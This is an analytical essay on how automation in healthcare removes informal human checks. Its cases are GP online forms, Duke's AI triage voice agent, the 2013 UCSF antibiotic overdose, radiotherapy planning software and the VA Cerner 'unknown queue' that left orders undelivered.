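HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, published in July 2024, describes a patient who went to their practice in person with a skin problem that they feared was cancer. Staff told them to fill in the online form, where they mentioned that they had had skin cancer before. Administrative staff sorted the request the next day, and a GP phoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer the GP suspected.

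While the patient was waiting for that appointment, the problem got worse, and they submitted a second form. Their new symptoms suggested a more aggressive cancer, but this time they did not mention their history. Administrative staff marked the request as routine because they assumed the hospital was already following the patient up. Two weeks later a GP saw the patient and referred them urgently, and the patient later needed complex surgery.

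The patient may well have thought the practice already knew about the earlier cancer. It was on the first form, but the person reading the second form would have had to connect the two. The practice's own investigator listed as contributors the way the tool worked with other systems to show a patient's history, the questions it asked, and how it fitted into the practice's other processes. A receptionist on the phone could have made the same assumption about follow-up, but in a conversation the receptionist could also have asked what had changed, and the patient could have objected.

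GPs told HSSIB that they worried about missing signs that a vulnerable person is at risk. They may not be able to tell from a form that somebody else has influenced what the patient wrote. They also worried about overtreatment, such as prescribing antibiotics "just in case" because a few typed lines do not show whether the patient has an infection that needs them.

It is hard to say how often forms cause harm. HSSIB found few serious incidents in the national reporting system, and cites researchers who call safety incidents in remote primary care "extremely rare". But staff at the practices it visited described harm and near misses, and admitted they did not always report them. Digital Health's *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report* adds that the investigators held focus groups with 35 patients from 16 practices and local networks, though these don't show how often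 harm occurs either.

HSSIB therefore asked NHS England, the body that ran the health service, to evaluate the risks. According to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England agreed that an evaluation could be valuable but said it had no funding to do one directly. It planned instead to explore ways of commissioning one by autumn 2025. It had also reviewed how one tool gained approval and judged the process robust by current standards, but that review checked the paperwork and does not show what happened to patients.

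### Duke's voice agent for cancer patients

Voice agents return intake to the phone, with software talking to the patient. American health systems now use them widely. For example, Pennic (2026) reports in *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* that WellSpan is extending them across its inpatient and outpatient care.

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is using a voice agent on its nurse triage line, where a missed symptom could be especially dangerous. On 3 December 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that Duke would extend the agent to all eight of its locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. The agent, Sage, made by Ellipsis Health,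 collects details from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. It is projected to save triage staff 7,200 hours a year.

Out of every 100 calls, about 49 that would once have gone straight to a nurse now go somewhere else first. Many were presumably about scheduling and never needed a nurse. But some may still reach a nurse after the agent has taken the details, which would be a delay for a sick patient. Yesil does not break down the 49 or report how many urgent calls the agent misrouted. Duke does not appear to have published its own account of the pilot, so it is unclear whether anyone counted the misrouted calls.

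A patient on chemotherapy might call to move an appointment because they feel worn out. A nurse taking the call might ask whether they had a temperature, since Yesil notes that even a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in such patients. A voice agent that sorted calls by their stated purpose would pass this one to a scheduler, but one that asked every caller about fever might do better than a hurried nurse. The published figures would look the same for either design.

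They could also look the same whether or not the agent was safe. If one in 100 diverted calls concealed an urgent symptom, that would be about five patients in every 1,000 calls to the line. The share going directly to nurses would still fall from 75% to 26% even if the agent missed all five. To find out whether the agent was safe, Duke would have to follow up the diverted callers, perhaps by checking how many reached an emergency department within a few days and comparing that with the period before the pilot. Yesil similarly recommends tracking clinical outcomes and how accurately the agent escalates patients.

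Software can respond to how a caller sounds as well as to their words. In Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*, Ellipsis executives say that Sage adjusts its tone to the patient's emotional state. That is useful, but an agent may detect distress and speak more gently without alerting a nurse. Ellipsis has also announced a partnership that lets Sage assess symptoms in real time. The announcement describes a product feature and does not show how Duke has set up its own line.

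The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that a different intake tool, which helps schedule newly diagnosed patients, chose the right clinician and time window in 29 of 30 past cases. With so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%. The risk is smaller than that range suggests because a coordinator reviews each answer before booking the appointment. An equivalent safeguard on the triage line would be a nurse reviewing the calls that the agent decided not to send to nurses.

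Gaps like this are common in the field. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of how developers and researchers evaluate AI agents. It found that 83% of evaluations covered technical correctness, 53% covered safety and governance, and 30% covered human factors. Only 5% followed a system's behaviour over time.

### The judgement that passes to the patient

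A patient who speaks to a receptionist can get help without realising which symptoms matter. If they ring about an appointment, the receptionist may notice that they mention a fever in passing or sound ill. With a form, or an agent that sorts calls by their stated purpose, the patient has to realise that the fever is important and report it. The hidden handoff particular to intake is the judgement of urgency, which staff used to share with patients. Patients may now be making that judgement alone, and nobody tells them so.

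Patients are often poorly placed to judge whether their symptoms are urgent. Mellor and colleagues found that 96% of receptionists could name at least one symptom of stroke, while surveys of the general public have found figures between 25% and 72%. The comparison is rough, since the surveys differed and the receptionists answered after their practices had received the study's simulated calls. An illness can also make its own symptoms harder to report. Someone having a stroke, for example, may be unable to type a clear account of it.

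Some of this burden existed before automation. The caller who said the word "stroke" did far better than the one who didn't, and both spoke to people. Researchers who listened to recorded calls also used "burden" to describe the effort patients had to make when a receptionist did not help. The more patients had to push, the less satisfied they were, according to MDDUS's *Helpful receptionists can boost patient satisfaction* (2016). A poorly designed form could put every patient in the position of those who reached an unhelpful receptionist.

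A form can take back some of the burden by asking everyone about a few danger signs, whatever they came for. It is hard to choose how many to include. HSSIB found that patients and staff may need different things from the questions. A GP deciding from a screen wants detail, but someone who feels dreadful may give up halfway through.

Some patients never submit an online request, so a review of the tool's records would not find them. UKAuthority's *Online tools deter some patients from GP consultations* reports that some people said they or others they knew were less likely to seek help if they had to use an online tool. HSSIB also found patients in different parts of the country who believed they could no longer get care from their practice unless they went online.

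### Calls that nobody answers

Receptionists can only notice a patient's problems if the patient gets through to them. One of the receptionists interviewed in the West Midlands said that patients were turning to online booking because they didn't want to be stuck on the phone at eight in the morning. Another described a bell at the front desk for calling help when the queue grew too long, and days so busy that she could not remember what she had done. Staff that busy are likely to miss things they would notice when it is quiet.

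Tampa General Hospital wanted to answer calls faster and reduce the number of callers who gave up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How Tampa General Hospital and startup Hyro rolled out AI voice agents*. Allina Health, which has 12 hospitals and more than 80 clinics in and around Minnesota, began using a voice agent in January 2025. About six months later, MedCity News (2025) reported that 80% of its calls were being answered within 45 seconds. That is presumably the time it takes to reach the software, since the agent greets callers who would otherwise wait on hold. A quick answer would not help a patient having a stroke much if the software then booked an appointment for the next day.

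Automation can also reach patients whom the front desk puts off. Some refuse to tell a receptionist what is wrong, but may be more willing to type it. The title of Litchfield and colleagues' paper quotes one of them. A voice agent can take calls at ten to six as easily as at noon, and it does not have a receptionist's personal likes and dislikes. However, Litchfield and colleagues warn that digital tools may favour people who are wealthier, better educated and more comfortable with technology.

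Neither route increases the number of doctors. HSSIB found that some practices limit how many online requests they accept each day, because accepting more than staff can read would be unsafe. Once a practice reaches its limit, a patient with an urgent problem has to know to phone instead.

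## Dosing: the 2013 antibiotic overdose at a San Francisco hospital

Staff can catch errors when they handle medicines, as well as when they talk to patients and read their requests. In July 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets that a robot had packed as a single dose, when the correct dose was one tablet.

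Robert Wachter, a doctor who headed UCSF's medical service, interviewed the staff involved and reconstructed the case in a 2015 book, *The Digital Doctor*. According to O'Reilly's *The Error*, an excerpt from the book, the boy had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* adds that he had taken the antibiotic, Septra, for years. The hospital had used electronic records since 2000 and its current system, Epic, since 2012.

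### How one tablet became 38½

A resident, a doctor in specialist training, first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), the ordering system's default for children under 40 kg (EyeWorld, 2017). A pharmacist then asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. According to Salber (2015) in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the resident typed 160, meaning the total dose. The system defaulted to the unit last used, so the order became 160 mg/kg.

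The drug's label, Pfizer's *SEPTRA Tablets* (2018), gives the content of a double-strength tablet as 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the two active ingredients. At 160 mg per kilogram and 160 mg per tablet, the order came to one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. The 38½ tablets therefore imply a weight of about 38½ kg. For a patient of 38.6 kg, the calculation would be:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

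6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets, or 38½ to the nearest half

The resident typed the correct number but the unit was wrong, so anyone who glanced at the order to check that it now contained "160" would have found it.

A doctor writing a dose on paper has to write the unit too. Software could require the same by leaving the unit blank until the doctor chooses one. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), a forum discussion of the book's excerpts, quotes Wachter as saying that all the extra clicks are why few systems do this.

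But paper orders could be ambiguous too. PSNet's *Medication Overdose*, from a US government patient safety site, describes a 1994 order for a chemotherapy drug that read "4g/sq m over four days". The doctor meant a total of 4 grams per square metre of body surface over the four days, but the patient received that amount each day and died three weeks later.

### The alerts and the pharmacist's approval

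When the resident signed the order, an overdose warning appeared. She assumed it was another clinically unimportant alert and clicked out of it. She had reason to assume this, because even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set off an alert, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*.

The MetaFilter discussion also quotes Wachter's hospital-wide figures. Staff placed roughly 350,000 medication orders a month, and pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of them, more than 5,000 a day. Doctors received 17,000 alerts a month, about one for every 20 orders.

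Most alerts of this kind don't need action. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, a study of alerts from prescribing software, researchers judged only 105 of 1,799 alerts to be both appropriate and relevant to the patient. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 94% of the time. Pharmacists on the wards made 86 interventions because of alerts and 158 that no alert had prompted, which suggests that the software left many problems for people to find.

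The order then went back to the pharmacist. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist* explains that UCSF required a pharmacist to approve every order before it went to a nurse. Automation had not removed this documented check. The Hospitalist reports that the system flagged the excessive dose at each point, but that a person let it stand every time. The pharmacist had asked for a correction to 160 mg and received an order with 160 in it, which presumably made the mistake harder to see. He was also working in a small satellite pharmacy that the hospital's investigation later described as too busy and prone to distractions.

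The resident and the pharmacist could each reasonably think that the other had considered the dose. She knew that a pharmacist would review her order, and he was looking at an order that a doctor had just revised at his request and signed.

### The check that disappeared with the robot

Before the robot, people had to fill approved orders by hand. Wachter saw this done when he visited the satellite pharmacy, which still filled some orders that way. In O'Reilly's *The Robot*, he describes how a label printed a few seconds after the pharmacist approved an order. A technician read it, then poured the pills from a bottle or tore them from blister strips. To fill the boy's order this way, the technician would have had to collect 38 tablets and half of another for a single dose.

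The order went instead to the robot, which UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. Wachter explains, in passages quoted on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, that the robot takes drugs from stocked shelves, seals the pills in barcoded packages and binds the packages together with plastic rings. A van carries them to locked cabinets on the wards. The boy's tablets filled about half a dozen rings.

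Technicians still handled the packages, but only to sort them by destination and put them in a bin. The hospital had also stopped having a pharmacist check what the robot had packed. The pharmacist who approved the order explained the reasoning to Wachter: "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate".

The robot was accurate in this case too, since it packed exactly what the order specified. The hospital had judged a pharmacist's check of its output unnecessary because of the robot's accuracy. Officially, that check would have been for packing errors, but it would also have served as an informal check of the order. A pharmacist holding six rings of tablets for one child might have wondered whether the order was right, and the robot's accuracy had no bearing on that.

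A person filling the order by hand might have stopped it. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a surgeon who blogs under that name, writes in *The downsides of automating health care* that a pharmacist counting out the tablets 20 years earlier probably would have questioned them. Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician almost certainly would have noticed. Neither can be sure, and in at least one case, handling the drug by hand did not prevent an overdose. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, needed two bags to hold the dose, and gave it. The patient died within minutes.

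That nurse handled an absurd quantity for a long time without stopping, but had also made the original mistake and so already believed that the dose was 8,000 mg. The colleagues who came to help with the resuscitation noticed the dozens of vials. A UCSF technician would have been more like those colleagues, having had no part in the error, but might have been reassured by a label that a pharmacist had already approved. Having a technician handle the tablets would have given the hospital another chance to catch the overdose, but nobody knows how likely the technician would have been to catch it.

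### What the barcode confirmed

The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had been at the hospital for about ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. According to EyeWorld, she had only ever given Septra as a liquid or intravenously, so she did not know from experience how many tablets a patient usually takes.

In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office*, Wachter recounts that the nurse thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose of 39 tablets (a rounded figure in that account). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and gave them to him.

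Scanning a barcode at the bedside compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order in the record. It can show that this is the right drug for the right patient in the amount ordered, but not whether the doctor ordered a sensible amount, unless someone has added a separate dose limit. The nurse wondered whether 39 tablets could be right, and the scan confirmed only that 39 tablets matched the order. Everyone before her had let the dose through, so she was now responsible for judging it, but the match on the screen made it look as though someone already had.

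Other checking machines have the same limit. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* describes a device that scans a drug's barcode and then weighs the tablets to check that the type and quantity match the prescription. It would sound an alarm if a pharmacist dispensed 37 tablets for an order of 38, but not if the order for 38 was a mistake.

Patients also sometimes catch errors, and this patient had taken Septra for years. But his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, according to Salber. That night he complained of tingling and feeling "numb all over", and MDedge reports that staff discovered the error only then. He later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

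### Automation bias

Wachter describes the nurse's decision as *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own doubts or other evidence. In O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, he describes people trusting software so much that they discount other sources of information, including their own eyes and ears.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) gives a simpler example. A nurse collecting a patient's evening medicines noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match the patient's medication record. The nurse accepted the display, which was wrong, and gave the patient a heart drug that caused a dangerously slow heartbeat and low blood pressure.

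The resident's mistake was different because she overrode a correct alert. Advice to trust computers less might have helped the nurse but not the resident. Both needed to know what the software had checked, which neither the alert nor the barcode scan made obvious.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often automation bias occurs among medical experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The question was whether each sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, and the wrong ones give an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, but when it occurred under time pressure, the estimates were further from the truth.

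The 7 per cent rate is calculated over all 560 assessments, including many in which automation bias could not have occurred because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where an expert who was correct received incorrect advice. The experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. The nurse had no figure of her own, only a feeling that 39 tablets was a lot.

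One possible remedy is for software to withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helps on the whole but increases false negatives, in which people miss something that is there.

Automation bias also weakens safety systems that depend on several layers of checking. Wachter uses the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Longreads quotes Wachter explaining that an error that gets past one layer usually meets another. Suppose each of three people misses one bad order in ten. If they judge independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If the second and third simply trust the first, the hospital will miss one in ten. At UCSF, each person had some evidence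 that somebody or something else had already approved the dose.

People in the field already knew of this danger. Four months before the overdose, Bokser (2013) used a toddler's case in *A Weighty Mistake* to discuss errors in weight-based doses for children, and warned that order entry systems can make staff complacent.

### After the overdose

UCSF carried out a root cause analysis, a structured search for the underlying reasons for an accident. According to Skeptical Scalpel, the analysis found that the ordering program was too complex, the nurse was on an unfamiliar floor, the satellite pharmacy was overloaded, and staff had alert fatigue, meaning they had learned to ignore warnings because they saw them so often. The hospital's culture, like that of most hospitals, may also have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer. Skeptical Scalpel commends UCSF for letting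 Wachter publicise the case afterwards.

These causes are common elsewhere. According to The Hospitalist, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, analysed 120 serious events linked to health information technology between January 2010 and June 2013. Eighty per cent involved how people and computers interact, workflow and communication, or problems with design or data.

More warnings would probably not have prevented the overdose, since the staff had already dismissed the ones they got. A stronger measure is software that refuses such an order outright. In 2010, Penn Medicine described a trial of something close to this, a hard-to-override alert that appeared when a doctor ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the generic name for Septra. The alert worked about four times as well as the control group's arrangement. But the university's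 review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, although none came to harm. At two of the university's hospitals, an order for both drugs later led to a phone call from a pharmacist instead.

The phone call is a designed handoff that lets the doctor explain an unusual order without having to work around the software. Calls take up a lot of staff time, so a hospital can require them only for a short list of dangerous orders. An order for dozens of tablets in a single dose would be a good candidate, because very few legitimate orders call for that many.

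### Whether robots and barcodes still make care safer

Wachter does not want hospitals to go back to paper. He said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* that patients are "far safer with computers than without them". He told The World that he would not go to a hospital that lacked electronic records and barcodes. A paper order could go through as many as 50 steps before the drug reached the patient, and at many of them someone could misread the handwriting or copy it wrongly.

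People make many errors when they give drugs without such help. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors*, a review of research on children's care, includes a study from a Turkish children's ward where observers compared each dose with the doctor's order. They found errors in 475 of 1,686 doses, or 28%. The ward then made several changes that did not involve automation, including armbands to identify nurses preparing drugs, earlier deliveries from the pharmacy and more nurses per patient. The error rate fell, but only to 21%.

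Robots and barcodes target these mismatches. KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills*, which describes UCSF's robotic pharmacy, reports that robots now seem better than trained pharmacists at getting the right number of pills in the right dosage. If so, returning to counting by hand to prevent a rare error would bring back many ordinary ones.

A study that defines an error as a departure from the doctor's order would have counted the UCSF overdose as a correct dose, because the robot packed what the resident had ordered and the nurse gave it. Lower error rates for dispensing and administration can therefore be accurate and still not measure whether staff are catching bad orders.

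Software can check the order itself, and sometimes does so better than people. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013) tested a program that looked for wrong doses of drugs that the kidneys clear. The program ran silently while pharmacists reviewed the same prescriptions in the usual way, and a senior pharmacist then judged both. The program made 143 errors and the pharmacists made 261, mostly by missing wrong doses. The two often disagreed about which prescriptions were wrong, so using both should catch more than either would alone. The study did not measure how busy doctors would respond to the alerts, because nobody saw them.

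Automated packing also depends on somebody keeping the orders up to date. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* analysed incident reports, including 20 about automated dose dispensing, in which a patient's regular medicines arrive already sorted. For two months, one patient received twice the needed amount of apixaban, which prevents blood clots, because the medication list was out of date. In another case, a pharmacy noticed that the prescription didn't match the list and prevented an epilepsy drug from being left out.

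UCSF could have kept the robot and had a pharmacist check only the doses that needed more than a handful of tablets. That would have added very little work, and the pharmacist would have seen this dose.

### Double-checking in radiotherapy planning

UCSF's robot took over handling a dose that people had chosen, whereas newer systems propose the dose itself. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed one such system for its first 12 months of routine use at a five-site North American hospital system. The software, which they call RadPlan, drafts radiotherapy plans for cancer patients. A plan sets out how much radiation each part of the body will receive, so that the tumour gets enough and the healthy organs around it get as little as possible. Clinicians review the draft and can change it.

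The study's 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff talked through their thinking as they worked.

With RadPlan, planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better by the hospital's usual measures, but staff were checking less. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's version, because it looked "good enough". Several physicians said they relied less on their own sense that something was wrong with a plan. In complicated or rare cases, experienced staff became more careful, and one senior oncologist ignored the software entirely. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in those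 cases.

The extra plans had worked as an informal check because a dosimetrist who had made three alternatives could compare them with the software's draft, much as the pathology experts had their own estimates for comparison. When the dosimetrist stops making them, a qualified person still reviews and approves the plan, so the process looks the same on paper. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

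The researchers saw no errors result from the lighter checking, and plan quality stayed within acceptable limits. Better first drafts may also explain why there were fewer alternatives. The study had no comparison group, and much of its evidence is what staff said about themselves. A more worrying finding is that by the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand, which would matter if the software were unavailable. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch, they could do it but took longer than they used to. That was an informal exercise with very few people, so it can't show how common the decline was.

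Some staff found their own ways to keep checking. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. A person who has predicted the answer is more likely to notice when the software's answer is strange.

The researchers also added a display that showed which colleagues had accepted or changed earlier plans, and why. Participants said seeing others override the software made them less inclined to follow it blindly. In a later workshop, clinicians proposed putting a red dot on borderline plans that had been approved with a single click, then reviewing those plans without the AI. But the dot would be another alert, and if it appeared on too many plans, staff might learn to click past it the way the resident at UCSF clicked past an alert.

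## Order routing: undelivered orders in the US veterans' health system

Thousands of orders at the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, never reached the staff who were supposed to act on them, unlike the UCSF order for 38½ tablets, which everyone who was supposed to see it received and let through. The clinicians who had signed the VA orders did not know they had not been delivered.

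The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, with more than 9 million enrolled veterans. In 2018 it hired Cerner, a software company that Oracle bought four years later, to replace the record system VA had built itself. The Spokane hospital was the first to switch, on 24 October 2020. VA's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), later investigated the undelivered orders, and its report *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) is the fullest public account of them.

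### How an order went missing

A doctor who wanted to see a patient again in four weeks entered an order, which the software was supposed to pass to the staff who book appointments. The doctor also had to pick a location from a drop-down menu. Each kind of order worked only with the locations that Cerner had matched to it in the underlying code, but the menu listed every location at the hospital.

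If the doctor picked an unmatched location, the software accepted the order and reported success. It then put the order in a list called the unknown queue, and the clinic received nothing. Hospital staff could not open this list, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily report of its contents. Staff then had to cancel each order and enter it again with a location that worked.

The unknown queue is an exception queue, which is useful because an order that the software cannot deliver is better stored than deleted. But someone has to know that the queue exists, be able to open it, and know enough about the patients to decide who is most urgent. Cerner knew about the queue and could open it, but the hospital staff treating the patients did not know it existed.

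The false report of success made this worse. An error message would have let the doctor pick another location in a few seconds. Instead, the software said the order had gone through when it had only stored it, so the doctor assumed a colleague now had it and had no reason to think about it again. The booking staff could not chase an order they had never seen, so once the doctor signed it, nobody was taking responsibility for the appointment.

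### The check in the old system

The old record system would have prevented this. The inspectors confirmed with a specialist that it warned clinicians who entered an invalid order and blocked them from signing it. Clinicians therefore learned of the mistake immediately, while still looking at the patient's record.

Someone had designed this check into the software, but clinicians may have thought of it as a form with strict rules about its fields. Nothing in the inspectors' report suggests that anyone listed it as a requirement for the replacement system. When VA changed systems, the queue replaced the warning.

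Orders could also be delayed under the old system. In late September 2020, a patient with swollen legs asked for new compression stockings, and staff ordered an appointment to take measurements. Nobody had booked it by the time the new system started a month later. Staff entered the order again in early December, but it went to the unknown queue. The patient still had no stockings in late May, when the swelling got worse and they went to urgent care.

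### How patients exposed the queue

Patients were the first to notice the problem, and some asked the radiology department about scans that nobody had booked. On 28 October 2020, four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported the problem to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 other lost orders. Staff had created these while copying radiology orders by hand from the old system to the new one.

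Patients who ask about a missing scan provide an informal check, which works fairly well if they know a scan is due and feel able to ask. Many patients would assume the hospital was busy. The technician's response also mattered, because the technician could easily have booked scans for the patients who asked and done nothing more.

Orders kept going into the queue long after the technician's report. According to VA, Cerner found that Spokane's queue held an average of 1,221 orders in December 2020. In May 2021 VA sent a safety team to the hospital. The team identified 60 concerns about the new system and ranked the queue among the three most dangerous. VA also rated the queue "very difficult to detect".

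A VA leader later compared the queue to a post office that stuffs undeliverable letters "behind a bush" instead of returning them to the sender.

### How many orders, and how much harm

Between October 2020 and June 2021, the software failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and 2,512 were for other services, such as follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals. One patient had 29 orders in the queue.

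In June 2021, VA clinicians began to check whether the delays had hurt anyone. They assessed 1,286 cases, involving orders from 273 different clinicians, and identified 149 adverse events:

| Level of harm | VA's definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of some bodily function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
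| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 |

That is about 12% of the cases assessed. The same rate may not apply to the rest of the 11,000 orders, because the inspectors do not describe the 1,286 as a random sample. They also did not verify VA's data themselves.

One of the two patients with major harm was a homeless veteran in their sixties with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, so nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park, with a plan to kill themselves. Emergency services took the patient to a local hospital, which admitted them to its mental health unit.

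Nobody can know whether seeing the psychiatrist two weeks earlier would have prevented the crisis. But this patient was much less likely than most to call the hospital about a missing appointment, partly because they also had possible cognitive impairment.

Almost two-thirds of the 149 events were minor, which VA defines as involving no injury, but this category can include long waits. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment, and by then a doctor had also diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. Such damage usually takes years to develop, so the delay may not have caused it, but 14 months without the planned treatment could have made it worse.

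### Repairs and their limits

In June 2021, a VA leader suggested that Cerner remove the unmatched locations from the menu, and Cerner finished removing them in September. In February 2022, 16 months after the launch, Cerner added a warning for clinicians who tried to use an unmatched location. Starting in March 2022, VA staff could list the queue's contents themselves.

The department also told each hospital to name one person responsible for checking the queue every day and two backups. The hospitals in Walla Walla, Roseburg and White City had these arrangements in place before they switched to the new system.

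Clinicians spent more than 450 hours reviewing the Spokane cases for harm, and a hospital leader estimated that staff spent another 597 hours reviewing the orders and carrying them out. Monitoring the queue took 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022, or a little over six hours a week. The old system did not need this monitoring because it sent invalid orders straight back to the people who wrote them.

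Orders still got into the queue. The inspectors found 206 on 16 May 2022. The director of VA's record programme then asked to meet them about their draft report. On 23 June the director told them that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 there that morning.

Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* reports an even larger gap, since the department's written reply put the number that day at five. But those five orders were only in Spokane's queue, as was the average of 28 for May, while the inspectors counted 522 orders across six medical centres. If both counts are right, the repairs were working well at Spokane, where staff had spent 20 months learning about the queue, and nearly all of the 522 orders were at hospitals that had switched more recently. Naming someone to watch the queue had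 evidently not been enough to keep it short at those hospitals.

### The dispute over blame

VA Deputy Secretary Donald Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of the report. He wrote that human error, such as data entry mistakes, was the main reason for unfilled orders, and that the queue was a failsafe that worked as designed. The inspectors replied that the evidence did not support blaming human error, because the software let clinicians sign invalid orders and made them look as though they had gone through.

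Both descriptions fit a clinician picking the wrong item from a menu that should not have offered it. But 273 clinicians had orders in the queue, which the menu explains better than carelessness does, and the menu is also easier to fix. The inspectors' draft had called the queue a "dysfunction", but they conceded in the final version that it functioned as intended.

Remy also argued that the count should not include the radiology orders, because most VA hospitals, including Spokane, do not let clinicians schedule radiology. He said clinicians had generated these orders by mistake for walk-in patients, so only the other 2,512 orders had gone unfilled. The inspectors replied that they had correctly counted the orders sent to the queue, and that radiology staff had to deal with each one.

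Remy's objection has some merit, since patients can often walk in for an X-ray without an appointment. The 11,000 figure is therefore a count of misdirected orders, and probably far fewer patients missed care because of them. But he cannot be right about all of the radiology orders, because the hospital discovered the problem when patients asked about scans that had not been booked.

The two sides also disagreed about who had known of the queue. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a Cerner workshop later that year as evidence that VA and Cerner had discussed it before the launch. Cerner's documents named a VA leader who had supposedly approved its use. That leader and their supervisor told the inspectors that they had not known about it, and the department could not produce the email said to record the approval. A Cerner vice president, whom the company put forward as its expert on the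 queue, did not know of any information that Cerner had given VA's record programme before the launch.

The inspectors narrowed their wording here too. In the draft they wrote that Cerner had not warned VA, and in the final report that it had not informed the people who would use the system. Remy's own evidence supports the narrower claim, because the notice to Spokane that he attached was dated 23 September 2021, 11 months after the launch. Even if somebody approved the queue in a meeting in January 2020, the software gave the psychiatrist who ordered the follow-up appointment no sign that the queue existed.

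Remy wanted a comparison with unfilled orders in the old system. The inspectors refused, saying that the old system did not accept invalid orders. That addresses invalid orders, but the patient who needed stockings had waited a month under the old system, presumably with a valid order. Without a baseline, nobody can say how much the total number of missed appointments rose.

The inspectors' most serious complaint was that senior officials had not acknowledged the harm. VA staff sent the programme's director details of it in December 2021. The following April, the director testified to Congress that there was no evidence the system had harmed patients. Remy's reply referred only to events that "may have resulted" in harm.

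Remy pointed out that when a VA leader asked hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest whether to abolish the queue, they were emphatically against it. They thought it made veterans safer now that they knew how to use it. The inspectors called this a false choice, since VA could keep the queue and still improve it. But they noted that the queue had not been switched on in the federal version of the software before May 2020, which raises the question of where undeliverable orders went until then. An exception queue that someone checks every day may well be safer than no queue.

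The inspectors had recommended that the department review why Cerner had not informed VA, and that it evaluate the queue and the efforts to manage it. VA OIG's online record lists the first recommendation as closed in September 2022 without being implemented, and the second as implemented and closed in February 2023. Oracle told the congressmen overseeing the programme that it was conducting a "thorough analysis" of the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Cerner addresses ‘unknown queue’ issue that caused harm to 148 veterans*.

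### The same queue in military hospitals

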